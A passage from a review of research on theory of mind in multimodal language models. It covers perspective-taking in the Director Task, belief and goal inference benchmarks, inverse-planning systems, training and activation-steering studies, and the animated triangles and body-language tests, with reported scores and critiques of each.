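Someone who asks for "the biggest pan" may mean one they can't see but know is in the cupboard. In the human experiments, participants learn from the procedure that only objects both people can see are part of the game. The basic prompt in the October study didn't include this rule, so a model could take the director to mean the hidden block.

The added sentence removed this ambiguity. With it, fewer than 1% of any model's replies reported her view correctly but chose the hidden block. Without it, 11% to 83% of the six GPT models' replies had done so. The models still made other errors, and chose the correct block in 53% to 96% of replies. Most of the wrong choices were the visible block with the largest number painted on it, so these errors came from misinterpreting "largest", not from using the wrong person's view.

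However, the sentence comes close to giving the model a rule for excluding the hidden block, like the one that people can follow when there is no director. The low error rate shows that models can apply the restriction once someone states it, but not that they would come up with it themselves.

Ambiguity was not the only problem. GPT-5.6 Luna named the hidden block in 12 of 800 replies when asked which block the director meant, but in 681 when asked which it would move. If it knew which block she meant, uncertainty about what she knew can't explain why it would move another. Changing the question to "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced the 681 only to 354. The same change brought GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol down to 2% or less, so the wording explains most of the errors for those three. The cheaper Luna models still show a gap between understanding the director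 and acting on her request.

### Why asking helped in one study and hurt in the other

Both studies tested GPT-5.5. When the prompt asked about the director's view, it moved the right block 83% of the time in the August study and 80% in the October one. Without that question, it scored 0% in August, so adding the question could not lower its score, and 93% in October, which left little room for improvement.

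Guo and colleagues point out that the studies used different scenes, wording and labels, and say they can't tell from their data which of these mattered. Whether the models could reason before answering may matter more. The models in the August study had to answer almost at once, so a question about the director's view may have made them consider it when they otherwise wouldn't have. The models in the October study could reason first, and at least one, Qwen3.8-27B, worked out what she could see in 751 of 800 replies when the prompt didn't ask. For a model like that, the question adds no useful information and can only change how it reads the request. This would explain both results, but neither study gave models the same prompts with and without reasoning.

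The October findings don't undermine the August study's main result. Zhang and colleagues asked about her view and about the move in separate prompts, so the question about her view can't have caused the 12.0%. That figure shows that most of these models acted on their own view when they had to answer quickly. The October study shows that several newer or reasoning models usually act on the director's view without a reminder, at least in simple scenes with a few blocks.

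The objection does apply to tests that ask for both answers in one prompt. The effect may also occur in written tests. In SimpleToM, a written test that Guo and colleagues discuss, GPT-4o was much better at saying what a character was aware of than at predicting what the character would do. Its predictions improved when the prompt included the awareness question and its answer. To separate what a model does unprompted from what the test leads it to do, a test needs a version that doesn't first ask what the other person sees or knows.

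### When the prompt leaves no doubt

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, used a Director Task closer to the human one, with objects on a four-by-four grid and opaque backs behind some cells. They told the models that the person on the other side had never seen the grid and didn't know where anything was, and they let the models reason before answering. Egocentric errors are therefore harder to attribute to the wording or to a lack of opportunity to reason. However, the study covers only older OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o4-mini).

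All four models did much worse when a hidden object fitted the request better than the correct one. The accuracy of o3, the best of them, fell from 98% to 59%. The researchers also gave the models the grid as text, with each blocked cell labelled. A better-fitting hidden object still lowered average accuracy from 95% to 42%, compared with a fall from 74% to 29% with images. The models were less accurate with images, but poor vision can't explain the errors they also made with text.

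Some requests required level-2 perspective-taking as well. If a person facing the model asks for "the rightmost book from my point of view", she means the one furthest to the model's left. When there was no hidden object to ignore, o3 handled such requests almost perfectly, while o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini often chose the object on their own right. All four models did very badly when they had to both reverse left and right and ignore a hidden object.

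A model can learn to swap left and right without imagining another viewpoint. To test for this, Prunty and colleagues used the Rotating Figure Task, which shows a room from above with a person in the middle and a symbol such as a 6 on the floor. An arrow shows which way the person is facing, which can be any direction. A rule that turns 6 into 9 works when the person's view is rotated 180° from the model's, but not when it is rotated by, say, 70°. The table shows how often the models correctly named the symbol as the person would see it.

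| Difference between the two views | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 28% | 34% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| o3 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |

GPT-4o-mini seems to have reported its own view, which is nearly right at small angles and wrong at large ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did best when the views were about the same or about opposite, as the swapping rule predicts. People answer accurately at all angles but take longest when the views are opposite.

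The models may also have misread which way the person was facing, since they had trouble with this even with the arrow. That is unlikely to be the main cause of o3's errors, because its accuracy in judging whether the person could see the symbol stayed between 75% and 79% at every angle. In the FlipSet photographs of Wang and colleagues, the two views are always opposite, so a model could score well using the swapping rule alone. To check for that, a test has to include the angles in between.

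### Signalling to another agent

In the Director Task, the model only has to respond to a request. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) has models influence what another agent believes. Its test, MOSAIC, puts two characters in a virtual room with two boxes. Marie knows which box holds a treasure, and her partner has to work it out from her movements, gaze, facial expression and words. The game lasts ten rounds, with a question and an answer in the third, sixth and ninth. Marie should help her partner in some games and prevent him from finding the treasure in others.

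The study covers 11 open VLMs with at most 15 billion parameters each, a text-only model, and a specially built system, PCM-LLM, though its conclusion gives a total of 16 models. It includes no closed models such as GPT or Gemini and no human players, so its results mainly show what small open models do.

Most of these models, playing Marie, didn't move or look towards a box consistently enough to tell her partner anything. The two LLaVA models mostly failed to move the characters to either box, which reflects their ability to control a character more than their theory of mind. InternVL3.5-14B did send clear signals when Marie was supposed to help, but her partner's choices were almost unrelated to them. Telling Marie to consider what her partner believed didn't reliably change the outcome.

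Speech sometimes influenced the partner's choice when movement and gaze didn't. In one game with MiniCPM-V 4.5, the partner ignored Marie turning towards the dark box, then chose it after she said that it probably held the treasure. In a game with Qwen3-VL-8B, however, Marie named the correct box and her partner acknowledged it, but he neither updated his recorded preferences nor went to that box.

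The models also received a written list of positions, facing directions and emotions, so poor image perception alone does not explain the results. When the researchers replaced the images with blank ones, MiniCPM behaved much as before, but InternVL3.5-8B moved towards the correct box more consistently in the games where Marie was helping. The images seem to have interfered with InternVL3.5-8B's use of the written information.

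PCM-LLM was the only system that did well in every condition. In 70% to 92% of its games, the outcome matched what the instructions given to Marie implied. It calculates each character's beliefs in a separate module and uses the result to choose an action. Its success shows that the game is playable, and Yan and colleagues suggest that an explicit link between belief and action is enough to solve it. But PCM-LLM is their own design and differs from the VLMs in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that this link is what the VLMs lack. Training two InternVL models to copy PCM-LLM's individual actions did not make them coordinate their signals. The researchers suspect that coordination depends on the whole course of a game, and propose rewarding a model based on its partner's final choice instead.

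## Can they infer beliefs and goals from watching someone act?

Unlike the director in the Director Task, people usually don't say what they want, so an observer has to infer it from what they do. If a woman walks past a table with a wine glass on it and opens a cupboard, she probably isn't looking for a wine glass, and she probably thinks what she wants may be in the cupboard. Two tests check whether models can make inferences like these from video and text.

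### One person searching a flat

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses 134 videos, made in a household simulator, of a person looking for everyday objects. Each video shows 36 actions on average. An accompanying text lists what is in the flat and what the person does, while the video shows what she passes and where she is heading. Half of the 600 questions are about her beliefs and half are about her goals. Each question has two possible answers, one clearly more probable than the other, so random guessing would score about 50%.

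In one example, Jennifer is about to open a cabinet that holds a bag of chips, a remote control and a bottle of wine. If she has been trying to get a cupcake, does she think there is one in the cabinet? The correct answer is yes, because otherwise she would have little reason to open it. Her belief is false, so a model that bases its answer on the cabinet's contents gets the question wrong.

People got 93% of the questions right. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading VLM when the test came out, got 94% right on questions of this kind when the object was in the container and 13% when it wasn't. Since 13% is far below chance, GPT-4V probably answered as if the person knew what was in the container, as young children do in the Sally–Anne test. That would also explain the 94%.

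GPT-4V also did badly on goals. In one type of question, the person opens a container, looks inside and closes it without taking anything, so she probably wants something else. People got 83% of these right and GPT-4V got 4%. Jin and colleagues suspect GPT-4V assumed the goal had to be one of the objects in the container. Across all the questions, it scored 44%, which is worse than guessing.

### Two people who may help or hinder each other

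*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) added a second person. It has 900 three-option questions about 225 interactions, divided equally among beliefs about where things are, social goals (helping, hindering or acting independently), and beliefs about another person's goal.

In one interaction, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah later moves it to the coffee table. She must have thought he wanted it on the coffee table if she was trying to help, but probably thought he wanted it on the desk if she was trying to hinder him. Because her action fits both explanations, each answer option pairs a belief with a social goal, and only one of the pairs offered explains her action. In another interaction, Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. The question includes the fact that Jessica knew what was in the cabinet, which rules out an honest mistake.

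People scored 93.5%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 56.4% and GPT-4o 50.6%. Guessing would score about 33%. LLaVA 1.6 34B, an open model, scored 93.6% on questions about where someone believes things are, but only 27.5% on questions about what someone believes another person's goal is. Shi and colleagues found that most models could infer a speaker's belief when told she was trying to help, but usually failed when told she was trying to hinder. Models would show this pattern if they treated whatever people say as what they believe.

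### What newer models score

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) published the most recent scores on both tests in October, in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*. The table also includes their own system, PIP-ToM, which adds a structured procedure around a language model.

| | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 32.3% | 63.6% |
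| GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 49.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | 99.7% | 91.3% | 94.6% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% |

GPT-5.4 is older than the GPT-6 models in the October Director Task study, so these scores may understate what current models can do. The GPT-4o score on MuMA-ToM is 13 points higher than the one Shi and colleagues reported, which suggests that differences in set-up affect scores and that small gaps between studies mean little.

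GPT-5.4 was as good as people at inferring beliefs but no better than guessing at inferring goals. A model can average near 50% and still get some types of question wrong nearly every time. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 44.7% on goals overall but 1.3% on the questions where the person closes a container without taking anything. GPT-4V had failed the same questions two years earlier.

Both tests supply the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to come up with the right explanation itself. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used 590 staged household scenes without supplying answers. The model had to describe what was going on, notice that someone held a false belief or needed something, and plan how to help. Nine trained participants did better than every model, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models often described what people usually do in a given room.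 In a kitchen, for example, a model might say that a person was cleaning the dishes when she was actually searching for something another person had taken.

### Working backwards from actions

An observer who knows what someone wants and believes can predict what that person will do. Inverse planning does the reverse, inferring goals and beliefs from actions by working out which goals and beliefs would make those actions likely. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed it in 2009 as an account of how people understand each other.

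The calculation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a goal and a belief once the observer has seen the actions:

P(goal, belief | actions) = P(goal, belief) × P(actions | goal, belief) ÷ P(actions)

The last term is the same for every combination of goal and belief, so it can't change which one is most probable, and the observer can leave it out. If each action depends only on what the person wants and believes at that moment, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

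P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(action 1 | goal, belief) × P(action 2 | goal, belief) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the observer divides each result by the sum of all the results.

The calculation also needs the probability of each action. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose what serves their goal, but not always:

P(action | goal, belief) ∝ exp(β × value)

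The value of an action is how well it would serve the person's goal if their belief were true. The number β sets how consistently the person picks the better action. Suppose she can walk to the cabinet or to the fridge, and the cabinet is worth one unit more to her. With β at 1.39, she is four times as likely to choose the cabinet as the fridge, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Doubling β changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. With β at zero, she chooses at random. A low β allows for occasional slips, but not for systematic errors of judgement.

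### Nina, the biscuits and the milk

Suppose Nina enters a kitchen where the biscuits are in the cabinet and the milk is in the fridge. An observer thinks she is equally likely to want either. She walks towards the cabinet, which has a probability of 0.8 if she wants biscuits and 0.2 if she wants milk. Then she reaches for the cabinet door, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. (All the numbers are invented.)

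- Biscuits: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28
- Milk: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03

The probability that she wants biscuits is 0.28 ÷ 0.31, or 0.90.

This assumes that Nina knows where the milk is. But she might want milk and wrongly believe it is in the cabinet, which would explain her walking there just as well as wanting biscuits would. Suppose the observer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she has this false belief if she wants milk. The 0.5 for milk then splits into 0.4 for the true belief and 0.1 for the false one. Her belief about the milk doesn't matter if she wants biscuits, so that row is not split.

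| | Before she acts | Walks to the cabinet | Reaches for the door | Product | After both actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants biscuits | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.280 | 0.78 |
| Wants milk, knows it is in the fridge | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.07 |
| Wants milk, thinks it is in the cabinet | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.056 | 0.16 |

The probability that she wants biscuits falls from 0.90 to 0.78. If the observer then learns that she does want milk, only the last two rows remain, and the probability that she has the false belief is 0.056 ÷ 0.080, or 0.70, up from 0.20 before she moved. The question about Jennifer and the cupcake requires the same inference, because her walking to the cabinet is evidence of what she thinks is inside.

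The inference also depends on what the observer saw earlier. If he watched a flatmate move the milk from the cabinet to the fridge while Nina was out, he can be almost sure that she still thinks it is in the cabinet. Her actions are then equally likely under either goal, and the probability that she wants biscuits returns to about 0.5.

Now suppose Nina opens the cabinet, sees the biscuits and closes the door without taking any, and that the probability of her doing this is 0.05 if she wants biscuits and 0.9 if she wants milk. Multiplying these by the products in the table gives 0.014 for biscuits and 0.072 for milk, so the probability that she wants milk is now 0.84. GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL-8B almost never got this step right.

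### Putting a language model inside the calculation

Working out the value of every action means planning ahead from each one. That is manageable on a small grid, but very slow in a flat with dozens of containers. BIP-ALM, which Jin and colleagues introduced along with their test, replaces the planning with a language model. It works in four steps:

1. It turns the video and the text into a single list of facts and actions, such as "the apple is in the fridge" and "walks towards the kitchen".
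2. It turns the two possible answers into two hypotheses about the person's goal and belief.
3. It gives a language model the facts, the goal and the belief, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to the action the person took.
4. It multiplies these probabilities for each hypothesis and picks the hypothesis with the larger product.

The language model learned what people do from 1,000 more simulated videos, without example questions. The best version used the small model LLaMA 2 7B and scored 76.7%. LLaMA 2 alone scored 50.3% from the text, about the same as guessing. Among the belief questions, the best version did worst on those where the object wasn't in the container, scoring 68%, but GPT-4V had scored 13% on them.

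BIP-ALM models only one person's goals and beliefs, and it got 33.9% on MuMA-ToM, about chance. Shi and colleagues therefore built LIMP, which uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe the video and GPT-4o for the rest, with no extra training. Each of its hypotheses covers what a person believes about the scene, whether she wants to help, and what she thinks the other person wants. LIMP then estimates how likely each of her actions and remarks would be under that hypothesis. For example, a woman who has just put a potato in the fridge is unlikely to tell someone truthfully where it is if she wants to hinder him.

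LIMP scored 76.6%, 26 points more than GPT-4o alone. Most of this gain came from the inverse-planning step, since LIMP got only 55.3% without it. A better description of the video helped much less, as GPT-4o got only 53.2% even when the researchers gave it the correct list of actions. Shi and colleagues explain that it is easier for a language model to write a lie for someone with a given belief and motive than to recognise that someone is lying. GPT-4o could evidently predict a good deal about how people with given goals and beliefs behave, but it didn't use this ability to infer goals and beliefs from actions unless a procedure made it do so.

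In both systems, researchers had decided in advance which mental states to include. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) selects them automatically. It starts with a few variables. While the answer remains uncertain, it adds another mental state or looks further back in time, stopping when the gain in certainty no longer justifies the extra computation. Liao and colleagues ran AutoToM with GPT-4o and got 83.0% on MMToM-QA and 81.4% on MuMA-ToM, compared with 44.0% and 63.6% for GPT-4o alone.

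A larger language model should encode more knowledge of everyday life, but it is expensive to train. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on simulated behaviour and used it to correct one with 405 billion. Their planner divides the small model's probability for an action after training by its probability before training, then multiplies the large model's probability by the result. If training doubled the small model's probability for "open the fridge", the planner doubles the large model's probability too, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

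This planner scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA. The trained small model scored 75.7% when it did the calculation alone, and the uncorrected large model scored 69.4%. On questions where someone closes a container without taking anything, the correction raised the large model's score from 21% to about 76%. Inverse planning can therefore give poor answers if the language model gives poor probabilities for what people do. The planner still scored about 80% in new settings such as a medieval castle and outer space, even though the small model had been trained only on flats.

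### Keeping what happened apart from what she saw

In the example with Nina, the observer had to remember that she was out when the flatmate moved the milk. PIP-ToM does this by keeping a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did. It then uses only the relevant records to adjust the probabilities in an inverse-planning calculation.

Liao and colleagues tested the records with 50 written stories in which a character sees an object in one place and someone then moves it. Each story had four versions, with two possible destinations and the character either watching the move or missing it. The models received complete lists of events, so poor vision can't explain any errors. GPT-4o always gave the object's actual location correctly, but it got the character's belief right only 57% of the time, and in all four versions for 6% of the stories. With PIP-ToM, it got all four versions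 right for 96% of the stories.

When the researchers removed only the separate records from PIP-ToM, accuracy on the unseen moves fell from 99% to 22%. In all 78 wrong answers, the system gave the object's real location. This is good evidence that facts the character didn't know were distorting the answers. The evidence only concerns GPT-4o, however. GPT-5.4 scored 98% on the belief questions in MMToM-QA, which suggests that newer models may need such records less.

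The scores of PIP-ToM, LIMP and BIP-ALM are measures of each whole system, not of its language model alone. Researchers built in the idea that people act on goals and beliefs, and in PIP-ToM they also sorted the evidence by type of mental state, much as the tests sort their questions. A user who shows GPT-5.4 a video and asks what someone wants gets performance closer to the 49.7% score.

### Training a model on the questions

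The other approach is to train the model to answer such questions itself. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (June 2026), Zhong, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a random 80% of the questions in each test and kept the rest for evaluation.

They compared supervised training with reinforcement learning. In supervised training, the model sees a question and learns to produce the correct answer without any reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it makes eight attempts at each question, reasoning before each answer. An attempt earns one reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts in each group of eight more likely.

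| | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 43.3% | 44% |
| After supervised training | 74.3% | 75.2% | 75% |
| After reinforcement learning | 83.3% | 81.1% | 82% |

Both methods clearly work, but the size of the second one's advantage is less certain. A fifth of MMToM-QA is about 120 questions, so the 9-point difference is about 11 questions, although the scores are averages of three runs.

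### Is success after training evidence of theory of mind?

A model that does well after training may have learned to infer what people want and believe, or it may have learned patterns specific to these questions. The second explanation is plausible because MMToM-QA has only seven types of question. A model could learn, for instance, that a person who opens a container expects to find what she wants inside, and that a person who closes it again wants something else. These rules are sensible, but they fail when someone opens a cupboard to put the shopping away. Zhong and colleagues chose these tests because their audit found no simple shortcut to the answers, but they acknowledge that the audit may have missed some.

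Earlier attempts suggest that the example questions matter a lot. Jin and colleagues and Shi and colleagues each trained a version of Video-LLaMA 2 on videos of behaviour without any questions from the tests. The model remained at chance on MMToM-QA and didn't improve on MuMA-ToM. Video-LLaMA 2 is weaker than Qwen2.5-VL, so the choice of model may explain some of the difference. But the trained Qwen model, with only 7 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-5.4 on MMToM-QA. Practice with the questions is a more likely reason for this than a better general understanding of people.

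Another test suggests that the model learned something more general. Zhong and colleagues gave it questions set in five new surroundings, including ancient Egypt and the Wild West. After reinforcement learning it scored 80.9%, only slightly less than in the flats it had trained on. After supervised training it dropped from 74.3% to 69.0%. The model therefore hadn't just memorised rooms and furniture, but the types of question were the same, so rules tied to those types would also have carried over.

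A harder check is to train a model on one test and evaluate it on another where the questions are asked differently. Zhong and colleagues did this, but only with written stories and a text-only model. Training on a test called OpenToM raised the model's score on that test from 46% to 83% with supervised training and to 89% with reinforcement learning. On another test, ToMATO, its score fell from 67.5% to 56.8% with supervised training and rose to 70.4% with reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to OpenToM.

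On the behavioural reading of theory of mind, a model must predict people reliably when conditions change. The trained models do this in new surroundings, but there is little evidence that they do it in new kinds of situation. Practice questions can raise a model's score without teaching it to infer beliefs and goals, just as new entries would raise the score of the lookup table that Hu and colleagues describe. Researchers could test whether the models have learned to do so by keeping the simulated flats and giving the people in them new reasons for what they do, such as tidying up, showing a guest around or hiding a present.

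### Looking for the belief inside the model

On the representational reading, the question is whether the model's answers depend on an internal state that represents what the other person believes. In the GridToM study, Li and colleagues looked for such a state using pairs of short videos in which a character either leaves a door open and sees what happens next, or closes the door and doesn't see it.

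With video and text, GPT-4o got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. It almost always answered as if the character were mistaken, the opposite of GPT-4V's bias on MMToM-QA. Li and colleagues think that models have learned the pattern of false-belief tests too well and overlook the open door. Either bias gives a high score on half of the questions, so a test needs to count how often a model gets both stories in a pair right.

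The researchers gave LLaVA-NeXT-Video a story followed by a statement of what a character believes, and recorded the activity of each attention head at the last token. Linear classifiers then judged from each head's activity whether the statement was correct, and did so well for many heads from the middle layers onward. Each classifier could only compute a weighted sum of a head's numbers, so it couldn't do much reasoning of its own. In the most informative heads, the activity also separated what was true for the character from what was true for someone who had seen everything.

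Li and colleagues then took the most informative heads and, while the model was answering, pushed their activity in the direction that the classifier associated with correct statements. They did the same with Qwen2-VL-7B. These are the scores with video and text:

| | True belief | False belief | Both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 53.2% | 42.8% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, after the push | 63.8% | 51.6% | 22.0% |
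| Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6% | 97.0% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after the push | 60.4% | 97.4% | 31.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Before the push, LLaVA-NeXT-Video got almost no pair entirely right, as would happen if it gave the same answer to both stories. Afterwards it often told them apart, so the activity in those heads does affect its answers. But 22% is slightly below chance, so the push didn't make it good at the task. The last three Qwen figures can't all be correct. If the model got 60.4% of the true-belief stories and 97.4% of the false-belief ones right, it must have got both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the reported figure is 31.2%.

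Pushing the model's activity towards the character's viewpoint helped more than pushing it towards the viewpoint of someone who had seen everything. This suggests that the improvement depended on the direction of the push, not just on disturbing the model.

It is less clear that the heads represent a belief. In GridToM, a closed door always goes with a false belief and an open door with a true one. A head that encoded only whether the door was closed and where things ended up could support the same classification without representing anything about a mind. Sahin and colleagues' finding that text-only models treat outdated photographs much like false beliefs makes this plausible. Stories in which the character closes the door but watches through a window would help show whether the heads track the belief or the door.

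*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, tests models on real video. A person wears a camera, and the model must answer questions about what she wants, what she believes or what she will do next, with no written description of the scene. The heads whose activity best allowed a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones were again in the middle layers, and pushing their activity towards the right answers improved the scores. The researchers also pushed heads that responded to whether the video was intact or distorted, to make the model rely more on the video. But the classifiers learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a right answer about someone's belief can come from general information about what people usually think in that situation. The study therefore shows that the models contain useful information that they don't fully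 use, but it doesn't show that they keep a record of what one particular person believes.

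## Can they read intentions and feelings from movement and expression?

In household videos, much of the evidence about what a person wants comes from objects, such as the cabinet she opens or the things she leaves behind. Psychologists have a test without these objects or any people, so viewers can rely only on movement.

### Triangles that coax and mock

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and most viewers described the shapes as characters with social goals. The Frith–Happé animations, which *What Do You Have in Mind?* describes, turn this tendency into a test with 12 short clips of two triangles. In four clips the triangles drift at random, in four they interact physically, for example by fighting, and in four one triangle tries to influence what the other thinks or feels. *Training for generalization in Theory of Mind* lists the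 plots of the last four as persuading, surprising, mocking and coaxing. In the coaxing clip, the big triangle gets the little one to leave an enclosure.

The experimenter asks people to describe what they see, without hinting that the triangles have minds. Scorers then rate each description from 0 to 5 for intentionality (how far it attributes mental states to the triangles) and from 0 to 3 for appropriateness (how well it fits the plot). *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* gives "they just move around" as an example of a 0 for intentionality, and saying that the big triangle tries to persuade the small one as an example of a 5.

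In the second half of their August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues gave this test to the nine models that had taken the Director Task. They turned each clip, about 20 seconds long, into one picture with 16 numbered frames in a four-by-four grid, and asked the model what happens in the animation. Three other models scored the descriptions. These are the results for the four clips with a mental plot, next to published averages for people:

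| | Intentionality (0–5) | Appropriateness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Autistic adults | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
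| Average of the models | 2.31 | 0.94 |

Every model scored below typical adults on both scales, though the models came much closer on the other eight clips. Their average intentionality score was 1.97 for clips in which the triangles interact physically, so they attributed hardly more intentionality to a triangle that coaxes than to one that chases.

### Could the still frames explain the gap?

Sampling 16 frames from a 20-second clip gives one frame every 1.25 seconds, so a quick jerk or a hesitation can fall between two frames. Such details matter to human viewers. *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution* reports that the way the shapes move predicts which mental states people see in them.

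Zhang and colleagues checked the grid format with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts video. The scores for its descriptions of the grids were about 86% similar to the scores for its descriptions of the videos. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check used three clips and a model that wasn't among the nine.

With numbers on the frames, five of the nine models gave their highest intentionality scores to the clips with a mental plot and their lowest to the random ones, while none did without the numbers. But the average score for the clips with a mental plot hardly changed, rising from 2.25 to 2.31 when the numbers were added.

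Four of the models also saw the frames in reverse order, without being told. Reversing the coaxing clip changes the story, because the little triangle now goes back into the enclosure. The average intentionality score of the models' descriptions fell only from 2.65 to 2.56. When the models saw a single frame from the middle of each clip, it fell to 1.96. The separate scores of these four models average 2.44, not 2.65, so the real drop may be smaller. Most of the intentionality in their descriptions therefore didn't depend on the order of events, and much of it didn't depend on movement.

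The still frames probably lowered the triangle scores somewhat, but at least some models would have trouble with the order of events in real video too. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) tested whether models could tell if videos were running forwards or backwards. Most did little better than guessing, even for processes that obviously can't run in reverse, and the best was about 29 percentage points behind people. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) examined the cause in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A simple classifier could tell a video's direction from the activity in an early layer of the language model 68% of the time, but only 51% to 53% of the time from late layers, so the model had some information about direction but lost it before answering.

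### Could the scoring explain it?

Before using the three scoring models, Zhang and colleagues tested them on 14 example answers from the psychology literature with known human scores. All three came within half a point of the human score every time. The researchers didn't compare the scoring models with human scorers on the nine models' own descriptions, which may be harder to judge. Human scorers also don't fully agree with each other. In *Judging meaning*, which used the animations with autistic and non-autistic adults, two markers reached an agreement of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and settled their differences by discussion.

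Two further checks found little bias. Leaving out scores that a model gave to another model from the same developer did not change the median intentionality for any type of clip. An earlier version of the scoring instructions included the human average for each type of clip, which could have pulled the scores towards that average. Removing the human average lowered the models' average from 2.46 to 2.31. The scoring models would have to be too harsh by two points out of five to explain the whole gap, which is unlikely. The small differences among the top four models are less trustworthy.

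The neutral request is a bigger concern. A model asked what happens in a grid of pictures might list positions and movements because the question seems to call for that, even if it could recognise coaxing when asked. Some people answer this way. In *Similarities and Differences in Theory of Mind Responses*, a participant with anorexia and autistic features said of the coaxing clip that the little triangle was in the box and the big one was going in and out, which is accurate but leaves out what either triangle wants. Psychologists also use a multiple-choice version in which people classify the clips and choose what each triangle feels. Giving the models that version would help show whether they fail to recognise intentions and feelings or just don't mention them.

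### What the comparison with autistic adults means

Zhang and colleagues treated each pair of scores as a point on a graph and measured the straight-line distance between points. The models' average is 2.13 from the average for typical adults and 0.73 from the average for autistic adults. Each of the nine models is also closer to the autistic average than to the typical one.

These distances compare scores and are not a diagnosis of the models. A model that wrote nothing useful and scored zero on both scales would also be closer to autistic adults (a distance of 2.94) than to typical adults (4.62), because the autistic averages are lower. The models also differed from autistic adults, scoring lower on intentionality but higher on appropriateness on average.

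Even in people, a low score doesn't identify a condition. People with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease and Tourette's syndrome have also taken the test, and researchers know little about why some people find it hard. Two people can get the same score for different reasons, and this is even more likely with a person and a model.

### Body language in films and sitcoms

Triangles have no faces or hands, so a model might do better with real people. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Motions*, built a test called Motion2Mind from four-second clips of films, sitcoms and reality shows. It covers 222 non-verbal cues, such as touching one's neck or crossing one's arms. The researchers took the possible meanings of each cue from a published dictionary of body language and chose the one that fitted the scene. They also included visible cues that mean nothing, such as when someone just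 happens to be sitting forward.

In the test, a model has to say which cue appears in a clip and whether a given cue appears. It also has to choose the cue that fits a gap in a scene, the mental state behind a given cue, and the next line of dialogue. For these last three tasks, it gets up to a minute of the script. The table shows some of the results. The models are old, and the human experts are doctoral students in clinical psychology.

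| | Does this cue appear? | What does it mean? (meaningful cues) | What does it mean? (meaningless cues) | What is the next line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89.0% | 76.3% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | 92.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| o1 | 45.0% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 45.4% | 64.9% | 49.4% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3% | 65.5% | 30.0% | 83.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 66.0% | 29.5% | 81.5% |

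When a cue had a meaning, the models identified it slightly more often than non-experts did. Their main mistake was reading meaning into cues that had none. For example, o1 interpreted someone sitting forward as showing empathy, and the smallest Qwen model never recognised that a cue was meaningless. The models seldom dismissed a meaningful cue.

Lee and colleagues also report that experts scored 81.3% overall for explaining cues, non-experts 69.3% and o1 62.5%. These scores aren't directly comparable because people and models explained different mixes of cues. The figures imply that at least half of the cues people explained were meaningless, compared with about a sixth of those the models explained. With the models' mix, non-experts would have scored about 65%, only slightly above o1, while experts would still have had a large lead.

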